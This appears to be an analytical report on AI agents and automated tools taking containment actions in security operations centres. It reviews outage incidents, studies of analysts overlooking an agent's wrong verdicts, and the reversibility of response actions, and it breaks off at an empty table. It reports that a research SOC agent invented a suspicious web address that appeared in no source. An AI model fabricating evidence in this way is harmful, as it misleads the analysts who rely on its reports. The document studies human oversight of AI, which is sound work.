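For decades, antivirus software has quarantined or deleted files that match signatures, which are descriptions of known malware, without asking anyone. On April 21, 2010, the security company McAfee released a set of signatures, numbered 5958, that caused its software to wrongly identify a core Windows file as a virus. The file, svchost.exe, runs many of the background services that Windows needs. *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, identified the affected machines as those running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. Microsoft (2010) warned its customers that a machine could restart repeatedly after McAfee's software quarantined the file.

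The faulty McAfee update also affected the public. According to eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*, police in Kentucky reported problems, and emergency rooms at several Rhode Island hospitals turned away patients without trauma injuries. Organizations with good central administration may have fared worse than others. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains that a McAfee tool for updating a whole company at once seems to have spread the bad signatures faster. The same tool could not deliver the repair because the affected machines had lost their network connection.

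McAfee released corrected signatures and a repair program that looked for a spare copy of svchost.exe on the same computer and put it back (ABC11, *McAfee issues manual fix*, 2010). The corrected signatures didn't help machines that were already offline. Someone had to get the repair program onto them by other means, so recovery time depended on how many machines an organization had and how many technicians could reach them. There is no reliable figure for the total.

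McAfee first said that the update had passed its quality tests, which was apparently true, but the test environment was unsuitable. 404 Tech Support recounts a later explanation from McAfee's chief executive and a visiting engineer. An engineer with about 15 years' experience had altered the environment to resemble that of a government defense customer, and nobody changed it back, so the fault did not appear. A test on one ordinary Windows XP machine would have caught it. Requiring a person's approval before the software removed any file Windows needs to run might also have prevented the damage, although malware does sometimes infect such files, which is why McAfee was examining them.

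Microsoft made a similar mistake on April 30, 2026, when it released signatures for its Defender antivirus software that classified two legitimate root certificates as a Trojan, a type of malware that poses as something harmless. A root certificate identifies a company, in this case DigiCert, that vouches for other certificates, and Windows uses it to decide whether to trust a website or program. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that Defender removed the two certificates from some computers. *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware* (2026), a notice on an Azerbaijani government security site, warned that this could disrupt checks on secure connections and signed software.

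This time the affected computers could still receive updates, and Microsoft had corrected the signatures by May 4. DigiCert's Hanspal (2026) writes in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* that updating Defender should have restored the certificates automatically. But Tech Newsday's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert root certificates as malware in false positive* (2026) reports that some users had already reinstalled their operating systems because they believed an attacker had got in. A software update can't recover the time people lose by acting on a false alert.

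Checking the new signatures against the certificates Windows trusts by default would probably have caught this error before release. The published accounts attribute the error to faulty detection logic but don't explain how it passed testing.

### One phishing report and a whole storage service

The Entra, McAfee and Defender incidents all began with a wrong judgment about what was dangerous. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage in February 2025 that did not result from such an error. *Cloudflare incident on February 6, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes the outage minute by minute.

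A Cloudflare employee was handling a report of a phishing site on R2, the company's file storage service. The employee should have disabled the site or the storage area that held it, but instead chose an action that disables an entire product for an account. This disabled the R2 Gateway, which receives every request to read or write a file in R2, on an account belonging to Cloudflare itself. All such requests began to fail for every R2 customer at 08:14 UTC, two minutes after the employee's action.

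Other Cloudflare products that stored data in R2 failed too. For instance, customers could not upload or stream video through Cloudflare's Stream service. Cloudflare lost no files already stored in R2, but it lost some of the logs it was delivering to customers, up to 13.6% of the data in deliveries to R2 and up to 4.5% in other deliveries. A customer's SOC might have needed those logs to investigate an attack.

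| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:12 | An employee disables the R2 Gateway |
| 08:17 | Critical alerts begin |
| 08:18 | An engineer on call starts looking for the cause |
| 08:42 | Engineers find the employee's action in the service's history |
| 08:46 | They try to turn the gateway back on, but the administration tool depends on R2 |
| 08:57 | A team with deeper access begins to re-enable it |
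| 09:13 | R2 works normally again |

Cloudflare's alerts fired within five minutes, but restoring the service took another 56. Unlike in the NCSA database attack, most of the delay came after detection. The engineers spent 24 of those 56 minutes finding out that a colleague had caused the outage. They had checked their dashboards and service logs, as they would for an ordinary software fault. A SOC that lets an agent isolate servers can expect the same confusion if the people who run the servers don't see a record of the agent's actions.

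The failed attempt at 08:46 is an example of what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The engineers had an administration tool that would have re-enabled the service in almost any other outage, but in this one the tool depended on that service. Apparently nobody had noticed this dependency beforehand.

Cloudflare calls the cause human error but places more blame on its systems, which let the employee disable a production service through a screen for handling abuse reports. The software had no check to recognize the company's own accounts and refuse to act on them. Such a check would have prevented the outage, and Cloudflare added one afterwards. It also began requiring a second person to approve unusual disablement actions. Approval would help only if the second person could see that the request covered the whole gateway, since an approver who saw "disable product, phishing complaint"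 might well have agreed.

### An emergency firewall change

Ten months later, Cloudflare had an outage while protecting its customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, software that many websites use to build their pages. Attackers could exploit the flaw by sending a site malicious data. Cloudflare's firewall inspects incoming data for attacks, but it kept only the first 128 kilobytes of each request in memory. Engineers began raising this limit to one megabyte so the firewall could protect more sites, as Cloudflare (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025*.

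While releasing that change gradually, they found that an internal testing tool did not support the larger limit. They decided to turn off the tool, which had no effect on customers' traffic and which nobody needed at the time. They made this second change through a different system, which sends a new setting to every server within seconds.

The engineers used a killswitch, a control that quickly disables a misbehaving firewall rule, to turn off the tool. They followed their standard procedure and had used the killswitch in earlier incidents, but never on this type of rule, which tells the firewall to run another set of rules. The killswitch correctly skipped the rule, but later code tried to read the results the rule would have produced and crashed because there were none. Sites that used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and a standard set of firewall rules returned errors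 to visitors. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles.

The change went out at 08:47 and had its full effect by 08:48. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50, and engineers had reversed the change everywhere by 09:12. A human on the loop could shorten this outage but could not have prevented it, because the change had taken full effect two minutes before anyone had a warning.

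Trying the change on a few servers first would have prevented most of the harm. Assuming traffic was spread evenly across the servers, sending the change to 1% of them would have caused about 0.28% of Cloudflare's traffic to fail instead of 28%. A defender may sometimes need to skip this step when an attack is spreading. On December 5, though, the engineers released the urgent change gradually and gained nothing by sending the unimportant one everywhere at once.

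Cloudflare already knew about this weakness. On November 18, 17 days earlier, another security-related change had spread across its whole network and caused an outage of about two hours and ten minutes. The company had planned improvements after that outage but had not finished installing them. Two weeks after the December outage, Cloudflare (2025) announced a program called "Code Orange: Fail Small" and gave it priority over all other work. Cloudflare later reported that it had completed the changes that would have prevented both outages.

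### The outages of November 2026

Several large outages within a week in November 2026 led to speculation about AI and cyberattacks. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA). The US government and the companies found no evidence that a cyberattack had caused any of the outages.

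The evidence of hurried defense is strongest for the NSA. On November 17, an internal network that its staff use to share classified information began to fail. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the failure on patches (software updates that close security flaws) to PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Some systems had not come back up after they were patched. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites an anonymous source who confirmed this explanation, and CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several more. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance" in a three-sentence statement. Both explanations could be true if the agency installed urgent patches during planned maintenance.

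The disruption lasted about three days. The NSA staggered its employees' arrival during that time because thousands of people logging in at once would have strained the recovering network. By November 20 the agency was operating under near-normal conditions, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). Nobody has explained publicly which systems failed to restart, whether the agency had tested the patches on a copy of them, or how many machines it patched at a time. Without those facts, we cannot tell which check would have prevented the outage.

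AI's role, if it had one, was also indirect. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that AI recently helped find widespread flaws in PHP, which led to urgent calls for updates. Matishak wrote on November 18 that it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw that the NSA was patching. No one reported that an AI agent installed the patches.

Less is known about the other outages. In *Sophos CEO On Why The Push To Prevent AI Attacks* (Alspach, 2026), Joe Levy, the chief executive of the security company Sophos, said that preemptive patching and reconfiguration explain "a lot of what's been occurring recently". He inferred this from the affected organizations' disclosures and said that it did not necessarily explain every case. Sophos also sells services to companies worried about AI-driven attacks. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, however, told reporters that the outages were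 unrelated and had distinct causes (ABC News, *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*, 2026).

The companies' explanations only partly support Levy. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, but did not explain what the fix was for. It also said the outage did not stem from "AI / agents". Apple blamed an internal update, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The banks are the most plausible addition to the NSA's case. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini (*A failure of implementation*, 2026) that badly installed patches were also linked to the banking outages. Forlini also cites a Washington Sun report that bank chief executives had told Congress the same thing.

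Forlini's interviewees explain how this could happen even where a person approves each patch. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that an AI model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance says that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, says the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". If so, that person has the same problem as the analyst with 20 seconds to approve an isolation, except that the pressure comes from the number of patches waiting.

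Steinhauer does not think this makes the patching a failure, and compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which annoys drivers but is better than a collapse. The comparison is a good argument for accepting planned interruptions, but a weaker defense of the NSA's outage, because a highway department knows in advance which road it is closing.

### What the causes have in common

Most of the damage in these incidents occurred because the defender reached a wrong verdict, acted on far more than the threat required, or released a change everywhere at once.

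| Incident | Who or what acted | Main fault | Time to recover | Check that would have stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, April 2010 | Rules | Wrong verdict, released everywhere at once | No total known | Test on an ordinary Windows XP machine |
| Cloudflare storage, February 2025 | A person | Excessive scope | 59 minutes of outage | Software that refuses to disable the company's own services |
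| Microsoft Entra, April 2025 | Rules | Wrong verdict, sent to many customers within hours | No total known | A second sign of compromise before an account is locked |
| Cloudflare firewall, December 2025 | People | Change released everywhere at once | 25 minutes | Trial on a few servers |
| Microsoft Defender, April 2026 | Rules | Wrong verdict, released widely | Up to four days until the fix | Test against certificates that Windows trusts |
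| NSA, November 2026 | Unclear, probably people | Hurried patching, details unknown | About three days | Unknown |

More accurate detection would have prevented the McAfee, Entra and Defender incidents, but not either Cloudflare outage. The phishing report may have been accurate, and the React flaw was real. A SOC that tests only whether its agent recognizes attacks would therefore miss two of the three faults.

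Adding a person does not reliably solve the problem either. People took the harmful action in both Cloudflare cases, and in December they were following the procedure. Most of the checks that would have worked are limits built into the software, which would apply equally to an employee, a playbook or an agent.

Public incidents make scope and simultaneous release seem more important than they are, because outsiders hear of an error only when it affects many people. If a SOC wrongly isolates one laptop, the employee complains, an analyst reconnects it and nobody writes a post-mortem. Wrong verdicts with small effects are probably much more common than this list suggests, and they may do more harm in total than the publicized failures.

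### Have AI agents caused an outage like these?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public account of a language-model agent causing an outage while trying to contain an attack. This is weak evidence that agents are safe, because few SOCs yet let them take such actions without approval. Companies also have little reason to publish their failures. Cloudflare's post-mortems are unusually open, and even a large, visible outage may produce only a statement as short as the NSA's. An outsider may not be able to tell whether a rule, a person or an agent disabled an account.

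Some engineers expect this to change. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by the software developer Boris Tane to make agents the first responders when a company's systems fail, with a person joining only if the agent gets stuck. Hochstein points out that this would automate a control system with what may be the most complex software people have ever built. These agents would keep services running rather than fight intruders, but both kinds of agent would have the power to restart, disconnect and reconfigure the same servers.

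An agent might have handled the Entra alerts better than a fixed rule. It could have looked for suspicious sign-ins, found none and asked a person before locking the account. But much would depend on how the SOC had set it up. Many people noticed something was wrong because the same alert appeared on so many accounts at once. If a SOC starts a separate agent session for every alert, each session gets an alert about one user's apparently leaked password and no information about the other hundred users. The sessions would also tend to make the same mistake, since they run on the same model with the same instructions.

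Releasing an update to every customer at once could also become a larger problem with AI agents. McAfee's bad signatures changed which files its software flagged as dangerous on all its customers' machines. Updating the model behind an agent changes how it weighs every kind of evidence, for every customer who receives the update. Blackpoint's agent, for example, is continually retrained. An engineer can correct a bad signature within hours of finding it, as McAfee and Microsoft did, but if a retrained agent starts suspending the wrong accounts, there may be no single faulty line to remove. The vendor would probably have to restore the previous version and then work out which of the new version's suspensions had been correct.

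## How well do analysts catch an AI agent's mistakes?

Analysts miss many of an AI agent's mistakes, and seeing the agent's verdict can make them miss more. The most direct evidence comes from a Microsoft trial in which analysts judged suspicious emails, some of them labeled with wrong verdicts. In a university SOC, analysts overruled an agent fairly often, but almost always to downgrade an alert. Neither study required analysts to approve isolating a machine or suspending an account, so the evidence is better for triage and dismissal than for containment.

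### Microsoft's phishing trial

Phishing emails imitate messages from a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. Employees of a large company may report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless, and Microsoft sells an agent that sorts these reports. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), a Microsoft employee, tested the agent by paying 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft to classify 25 emails each as malicious or not.

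The trial assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) got the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "Aware" group (56 analysts) saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, and got the emails with malicious verdicts first.
- The "Blind" group (59 analysts) got the emails in the same order as the Aware group but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

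The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors. To create a missed attack, Bono changed a malicious email's verdict to "not malicious" and attached an explanation written for a harmless email. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each analyst's 25 emails included one missed attack and one legitimate email with a "malicious" verdict. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its other verdicts were correct, which was true of the emails they reviewed.

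| Email | Agent's verdict | Control analysts who got it wrong | Aware analysts who got it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Not malicious (wrong) | 17% | 46% |
| Legitimate | Malicious (wrong) | 48% | 54% |
| Attack | Malicious (correct) | 18% | 12% |
| Legitimate | Not malicious (correct) | 35% | 14% |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts were much better at clearing legitimate emails but much worse at spotting the attacks the agent had missed. A "not malicious" verdict may have made analysts more willing to call an email harmless, which would explain both changes. The differences for malicious verdicts were not statistically significant.

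These percentages come from few decisions, because each analyst saw only one error of each kind. In the Aware group, 26 of 56 analysts let the missed attack through, compared with 9 of 52 in the control group. A rough 95% confidence interval for the increase is 12 to 46 percentage points. For wrong malicious verdicts, the interval runs from 13 points fewer errors to 25 points more, so the trial detected no effect but does not establish that analysts resist those verdicts.

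Bono concludes that the analysts were not rubber-stamping malicious verdicts. The time they spent gives this some support, since the Aware group averaged 2.8 minutes on each malicious email and the control group 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match its totals only as minutes.) But 30 of the 56 analysts agreed with the agent that a legitimate email was malicious. The agent probably didn't cause most of those errors, since 25 of the 52 control analysts made the same mistake unaided. Still, a SOC that relies on analysts to stop an agent from acting on false alarms needs them to be right much more than half the time.

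The order of the emails may explain part of the result for missed attacks. In the Aware group, the missed attack always came after the five emails with malicious verdicts, somewhere among 19 legitimate ones, while Control analysts could see it at any point. By the time Aware analysts reached it, they may have been tired or have stopped expecting attacks. The Blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its results could help separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but Bono reports results on planted errors only for the other two groups. The planted errors also came from only ten attacks and five legitimate emails, so a few unusually hard ones could have affected the rates.

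### Should anyone read the emails the agent clears?

Microsoft's product already closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono argues that the trial supports this because analysts tend to agree with a "not malicious" verdict even when it is wrong, so having them read those emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

If analysts read only the emails the agent flags as malicious, they find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. In a more pessimistic calculation, where 20% of emails are malicious and the agent makes as many errors as in the trial, they find 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from not reviewing the emails the agent cleared, and 17% from its verdicts and explanations.

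A critic can conclude from the same 46% that review is failing where a SOC most needs it. An analyst at least sees a legitimate email that the agent wrongly flags, but mistaken dismissals rarely come to light on their own. On this view, the SOC should fix the review instead of abolishing it.

To see how much is at stake, suppose a company's employees report 1,000 emails a week and 120 of them are attacks, about the same share as in Microsoft's sample. Suppose also that the agent flags 80% of the attacks and that 80% of its malicious verdicts are correct, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. Applying the trial's error rates and reading times gives roughly these results:

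| Arrangement | Attacks caught | Legitimate emails wrongly flagged | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 95 | 310 | 39 |
| Analysts see the verdicts and read only the malicious ones | 84 | 13 | 6 |
| Analysts see the verdicts and read every email | 97 | 130 | 32 |

Analysts who read every email with the agent's help do slightly better on all three measures than analysts who work without it. If they skip the emails the agent cleared, they save 26 hours a week but miss 13 more attacks, so reading those emails takes about two hours for each extra attack caught. A SOC may have better uses for that time. But review has more than the minimal benefit Bono attributes to it, because analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict still caught the attack 54% of the time.

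Bono also says that the productivity gains come without reducing protection, because the agent made no statistically significant difference to the share of attacks caught when it was 80% accurate. That share averaged 79% in the control group and 70% with the agent. After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono estimates a loss of four percentage points. A trial of this size can't distinguish that from no loss, but in the example it would mean missing about five more attacks a week.

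If someone auditing closed alerts sees the agent's verdict and behaves like the Aware group, they will find only about half of the attacks the agent missed, and so underestimate its miss rate by about half. Control analysts caught 83% of the same attacks, although they also flagged many more legitimate emails. An auditor who judges each email before seeing the verdict would probably give a more accurate estimate.

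The same problem affects Blackpoint's trial period for its account-suspending agent. If the analysts who checked the agent's recommendations saw them before making up their own minds, they agreed partly because of what they had seen.

### Four months with an agent in a university SOC

A trial with planted errors shows how often analysts miss them, but the analysts know that their answers affect only their pay. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of real work, in which two doctoral students served as Tier 1 analysts in a large university's SOC for 14 months. The students built an agent called the Companion and offered it to other analysts for the last four months.

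An analyst gives the Companion a ticket, the SOC's record of an alert and its investigation. The Companion searches logs, checks the reputation of outside addresses, finds out who owns the device and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can only read data. The analyst decides what goes into the final report and closes the ticket.

The researchers compared the Companion's drafts with six analysts' final reports on 108 tickets. Analysts reused at least some of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%), kept its verdict on 72 (67%) and kept its recommendation on 74 (69%). Those who rejected the recommendation, which was in the last few sentences, usually kept the rest of the draft. This is good evidence that analysts were making their own judgments, because someone who approved reports unread would not remove only the recommendation.

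Many of the analysts' changes relied on local knowledge. The Companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule about Cloudflare tunnels, which can connect a private computer to the internet. Such a connection might look suspicious at a bank, but students at this university often run their own devices, and the Companion had no tool for checking how common tunnels were there. The analysts were probably right about most of these alerts, but an intruder using a tunnel would set off the same alert, and analysts could close it as benign too.

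Analysts also caught some mistakes. One alert linked to background reading on a known piece of malware, and the Companion reported the malware as if it had been found on the university's machine. On another ticket, the Companion invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address came from.

Banstola and colleagues say these observations seem to ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much, but the direction of the changes is less reassuring. Analysts changed 36 verdicts and made 34 of them less serious. They removed the recommended action on 34 tickets and never added an action or replaced one with something stronger. The published counts also imply that they accepted all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts. Those 38 alerts may have included no attacks, since most alerts are harmless.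 But the study contains no example of an analyst catching an attack that the Companion had called benign, the kind of error that Microsoft's analysts missed more often when they saw the verdict.

The study cannot measure how accurate the Companion or the analysts were, because nobody independently investigated the tickets. If both missed an attack, the researchers counted that as agreement. When an analyst changed the Companion's verdict, that does not prove the Companion was wrong. Of the seven tickets that the Companion labeled malicious and the analyst closed as benign, the researchers found one clear error by the Companion and considered the other six judgment calls.

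The analysts and tickets were not typical either. Analysts chose when to use the Companion, so they may have picked tickets they expected it to handle well. Managers gave access only to more experienced analysts, to reduce the risk of overlooked errors. Three of the six analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets. The analysts also had reason to be careful, because the SOC had not officially adopted the tool and they used it at their own risk. New staff required to use an approved product might check its output less.

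The analysts barely used the Companion until it began attaching screenshots of its evidence, but by the fifteenth week of the study they were putting 65% of the SOC's tickets through it. Near the end, one of the three main users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The three thought it saved them 30% to 50% of their time.

### A benchmark of helpful answers

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) describes a larger experiment on alert investigation. The Alliance, an industry association, had 148 people with SOC or incident response experience investigate two simulated alerts, one about access to stored files and one about failed logins. It randomly assigned them to use either ordinary security software or an agent made by Dropzone AI. Dropzone is a corporate member of the Alliance and supported the project but, according to a Cloud Security Alliance press release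 (2025), had no influence on the research content.

People with the agent finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. The Alliance also says they were 22% and 29% more accurate. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy scores of 97% with the agent against 86% without it for the first alert, and 85% against 81% for the second, which are relative improvements of only about 13% and 5%. The figures may measure different things, but neither source explains the difference.

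A larger problem for oversight is that neither account mentions any deliberate errors by the agent. The benchmark shows that people do better work with a helpful tool, but it cannot show what they do when the tool is wrong. The two groups reported similar confidence, 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale, which Virtualization Review treats as a sign that the improvement did not come from overreliance. But people who rely too heavily on a tool that happens to be right would be just as accurate and could easily report the same confidence.

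After using the agent, 94% of participants had a more positive view of AI in security. That should help adoption, but early success may also lead people to check less. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, asked people to triage simulated alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. Those who saw several correct recommendations early on often began accepting recommendations almost automatically, while those who saw an early error remained skeptical even after the tool improved. Participants also accepted assertively worded recommendations more readily.

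This fits a common view of how people develop trust, but the evidence is weak. The paper describes its participants without giving their number and says that not all were professional analysts. It also says that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some participants could have met early errors.

### Why people go along with a wrong verdict

Analysts might accept a wrong verdict because they never looked at the evidence against it, or because they looked but trusted the agent more. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the first "weak automation bias" and the second "strong automation bias". They treat the weak form, which closely resembles complacency, as a kind of negligence. The strong form means deferring to a machine's judgment over one's own.

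Two experiments in medicine tested how people respond to wrong advice from software. In one, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with software that sometimes gave wrong advice. The wrong advice led to more prescribing errors, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed it. In the other, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. On 67 of 560 estimates, they abandoned their own assessment for the AI's, and in 38 of those cases their own had been correct. Time pressure did not make them defer to the AI more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

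The distinction is useful to a SOC because the two forms need different remedies. An analyst who doesn't open the evidence may need more time or fewer alerts, but more time will not help one who has seen the fake login page and still believes the agent.

We cannot determine from Bono's data which form was more common. The Aware group spent less time on legitimate emails than the control group (1.8 minutes versus 2.4), which hints at the weak form. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the paper does not report which files each analyst opened.

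Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute both complacency and automation bias to excessive trust in automation. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of their review, automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis, and when users can't see how confident it is in each case. Workload, time limits and how an organization assigns accountability also matter. Microsoft's analysts had an overall accuracy rate and a definite verdict on each email, but apparently no confidence score showing which verdicts were doubtful. The university analysts received drafts, many of which expressed uncertainty, and changed the verdicts in those most often.

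Some of Microsoft's analysts may also have had good reason to agree with the agent. Of every 100 emails the agent cleared, about 5 were attacks. Judging by the control group, an analyst working alone would flag about 4 of those 5 attacks, but also about 33 of the 95 legitimate emails. So if a cleared email looked malicious to an analyst, the chance that it was an attack was about 4 in 37, or 11%. An analyst who wanted to be right as often as possible should usually have agreed with the agent. The pay scheme also encouraged agreement, because it gave four points for correctly identifying an attack and one for correctly identifying a legitimate email, which was not enough to make disagreeing worthwhile when the chance of an attack was 11%.

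Jovchevski and colleagues consider a similar objection, that it may be rational for people who lack confidence in their own judgment to defer to an AI. They reply with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. The officer knows that the AI learned from data with too few such applicants, but accepts its high-risk rating because the AI has been accurate in the past. Accepting the rating is biased even if the officer feels unsure, because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the AI in this case.

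The reply applies better to the university than to Microsoft's trial. The university analysts had a specific reason to overrule the Companion, because they knew it could not determine how common tunnels were. Microsoft's analysts knew only that 5% of the "not malicious" verdicts were wrong. Some of the 46% who missed the attack may have been careless, and others may have reasonably accepted a verdict that was probably right. Even reasonable acceptance is a problem for the SOC, because an analyst who defers whenever the agent is probably right adds no protection in the rare cases where it is wrong.

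An unbiased analyst can also miss an error if the evidence against the verdict is unavailable. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five common methods for getting language models to reason through alerts and found that missed attacks were strongly associated with incomplete evidence gathering. Asking a model to review its conclusion in the same session sometimes introduced new errors. A redesigned agent that had to meet a stricter standard of evidence before closing an alert reduced the share of missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1%. Microsoft's analysts had every relevant file in a folder, so missing evidence was not a problem for them.

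There is no general error rate that a SOC can borrow from other fields. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before they saw an AI's advice. Members of the public then followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. Committing to an answer first may partly explain why these rates are far below Microsoft's 46%, but the tasks and participants were also very different. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

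### What analysts would prefer

Human approval of AI actions is common in SOCs, but analysts may not want to provide it. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*. The analysts preferred tasks to be done entirely by humans or fully automated, and had little desire to share them with a machine.

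The university analysts behaved somewhat similarly, even though they chose to use the Companion. They sent it further messages on only 17 of 108 tickets. Of the final reports, 59 were almost identical to the Companion's draft and 28 were largely rewritten, with few in between. They seem to have used the Companion more to get a finished report than to work through the investigation with it.

Sterz and colleagues count an overseer's intentions among the conditions for effective oversight, and an analyst who thinks a task should be fully automated has little reason to examine each request closely. Still, this preference doesn't show how well the analyst performs, because people might dislike a shared task that they do well. Tilbury and Flowerday recommend introducing automation gradually so that analysts accept it. This may reduce resistance, but seeing few errors along the way could also encourage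 analysts to stop checking.

### Nobody has measured approval of live containment

None of these studies measured how often an analyst would stop an agent from wrongly isolating a server or disabling an account. The closest figure is from Microsoft's trial, where 54% of the Aware group agreed with a verdict that wrongly labelled an email malicious. If their agreement had allowed an agent to suspend the sender's account, more than half of the mistaken suspensions would have gone ahead. But the analysts only had to judge whether an email was malicious, and someone approving containment also has to judge whether the action is proportionate to the threat.

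Analysts might be more careful with containment because they know that a mistake will disrupt people's work. The university analysts' habit of deleting recommended actions is some evidence for this. But the Companion could not carry out its recommendations, so deleting one also saved the analysts work. When an agent is ready to act, an analyst who refuses may be left responsible for an intrusion, so the same people might approve actions they would have deleted from a report.

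Analysts approving an agent's actions would also have less time than those in Microsoft's trial, who took about two minutes per email, six times the 20-second approval window in the clerk's case. Errors were also unusually common in the trial, at two in every 25 emails, and most analysts finished within about an hour. An analyst who sees one wrong isolation request in 200, over several months of night shifts, has far less practice at refusing requests and more reason to expect the next one to be correct.

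A SOC could measure how well analysts catch the agent's mistakes by giving them simulated requests that look like its usual ones. Some should be based on a wrong verdict, and in others the agent should have identified a real threat but proposed an action that affects too many systems. Analysts would need to decide within the usual time limit, and a comparison group would need to judge the same cases without seeing the agent's recommendation. An analyst who refused every request would catch every mistake, so the SOC would also have to count how many justified requests analysts refuse.

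## Which response actions can be undone?

Analysts will miss some of an agent's mistakes, so a SOC needs to know which ones it can reverse. People often divide response actions into reversible and irreversible ones, but they disagree about which are which. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes an experimental SOC system that can cut off a login session without approval because the paper classes this as reversible. The system needs a person's approval to disconnect a machine, which the paper classes as irreversible. But according to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, an administrator can reconnect an isolated machine at any time. A session that has ended can't be restored, so the user has to start a new one.

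### Four parts of reversibility

A yes-or-no label hides four separate questions:

- Can the SOC restore the earlier state?
- How long does that take once someone decides to do it?
- What harm do people suffer in the meantime?
- Will anyone notice that the action was a mistake?

If harm builds up at a steady rate, the total harm from a mistaken action is roughly

L + h × (N + R)

where L is the loss that nobody can restore, h is the harm per hour, N is the number of hours until someone notices the mistake, and R is the number of hours it takes to reverse it.

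Suppose an agent wrongly isolates the accounts clerk's laptop, which costs the company £30 an hour in lost work. The clerk calls after 6 minutes and an analyst reconnects the laptop 24 minutes later, so the mistake costs £15. Now suppose the agent wrongly disables the account that a payment system uses, which costs the company £20,000 an hour. For two hours the engineers think the payment software has crashed, and then re-enabling the account takes 3 minutes. That mistake costs £41,000, and a faster way to re-enable the account could have saved at most £1,000 of it, because the rest was lost while the engineers were looking for the cause.

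Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, say that an earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, whoever reverses the action has the authority to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They sort the actions of AI agents into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". They put changes to access, credentials or availability in the second most serious class, "hard to recover", and suggest that an agent ask a person before making each one.

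This is a cautious default, but it puts a clerk's laptop in the same class as the server that handles every login in the company. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the class mixes different cases. Their ratings are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's suggestions, only 75 of the new ratings matched the original draft, and 67 were more serious.

In one of their experiments, an agent edited a file, a colleague made a later edit, and software then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. The rollback script that SENTINEL-RL attaches to each proposed action could cause the same problem. If an agent disables an account by mistake and an administrator later keeps it disabled because an intruder had access to it, running the script would let the intruder back in. Whoever reverses an action therefore has to check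 first what has changed since it was taken.

### Ten common actions

The table applies the four questions to ten actions, assuming the SOC has someone on duty and its tools work. The times are rough estimates.

| Action | Can the SOC restore the earlier state? | Time to reverse | Harm in the meantime | Will anyone notice a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
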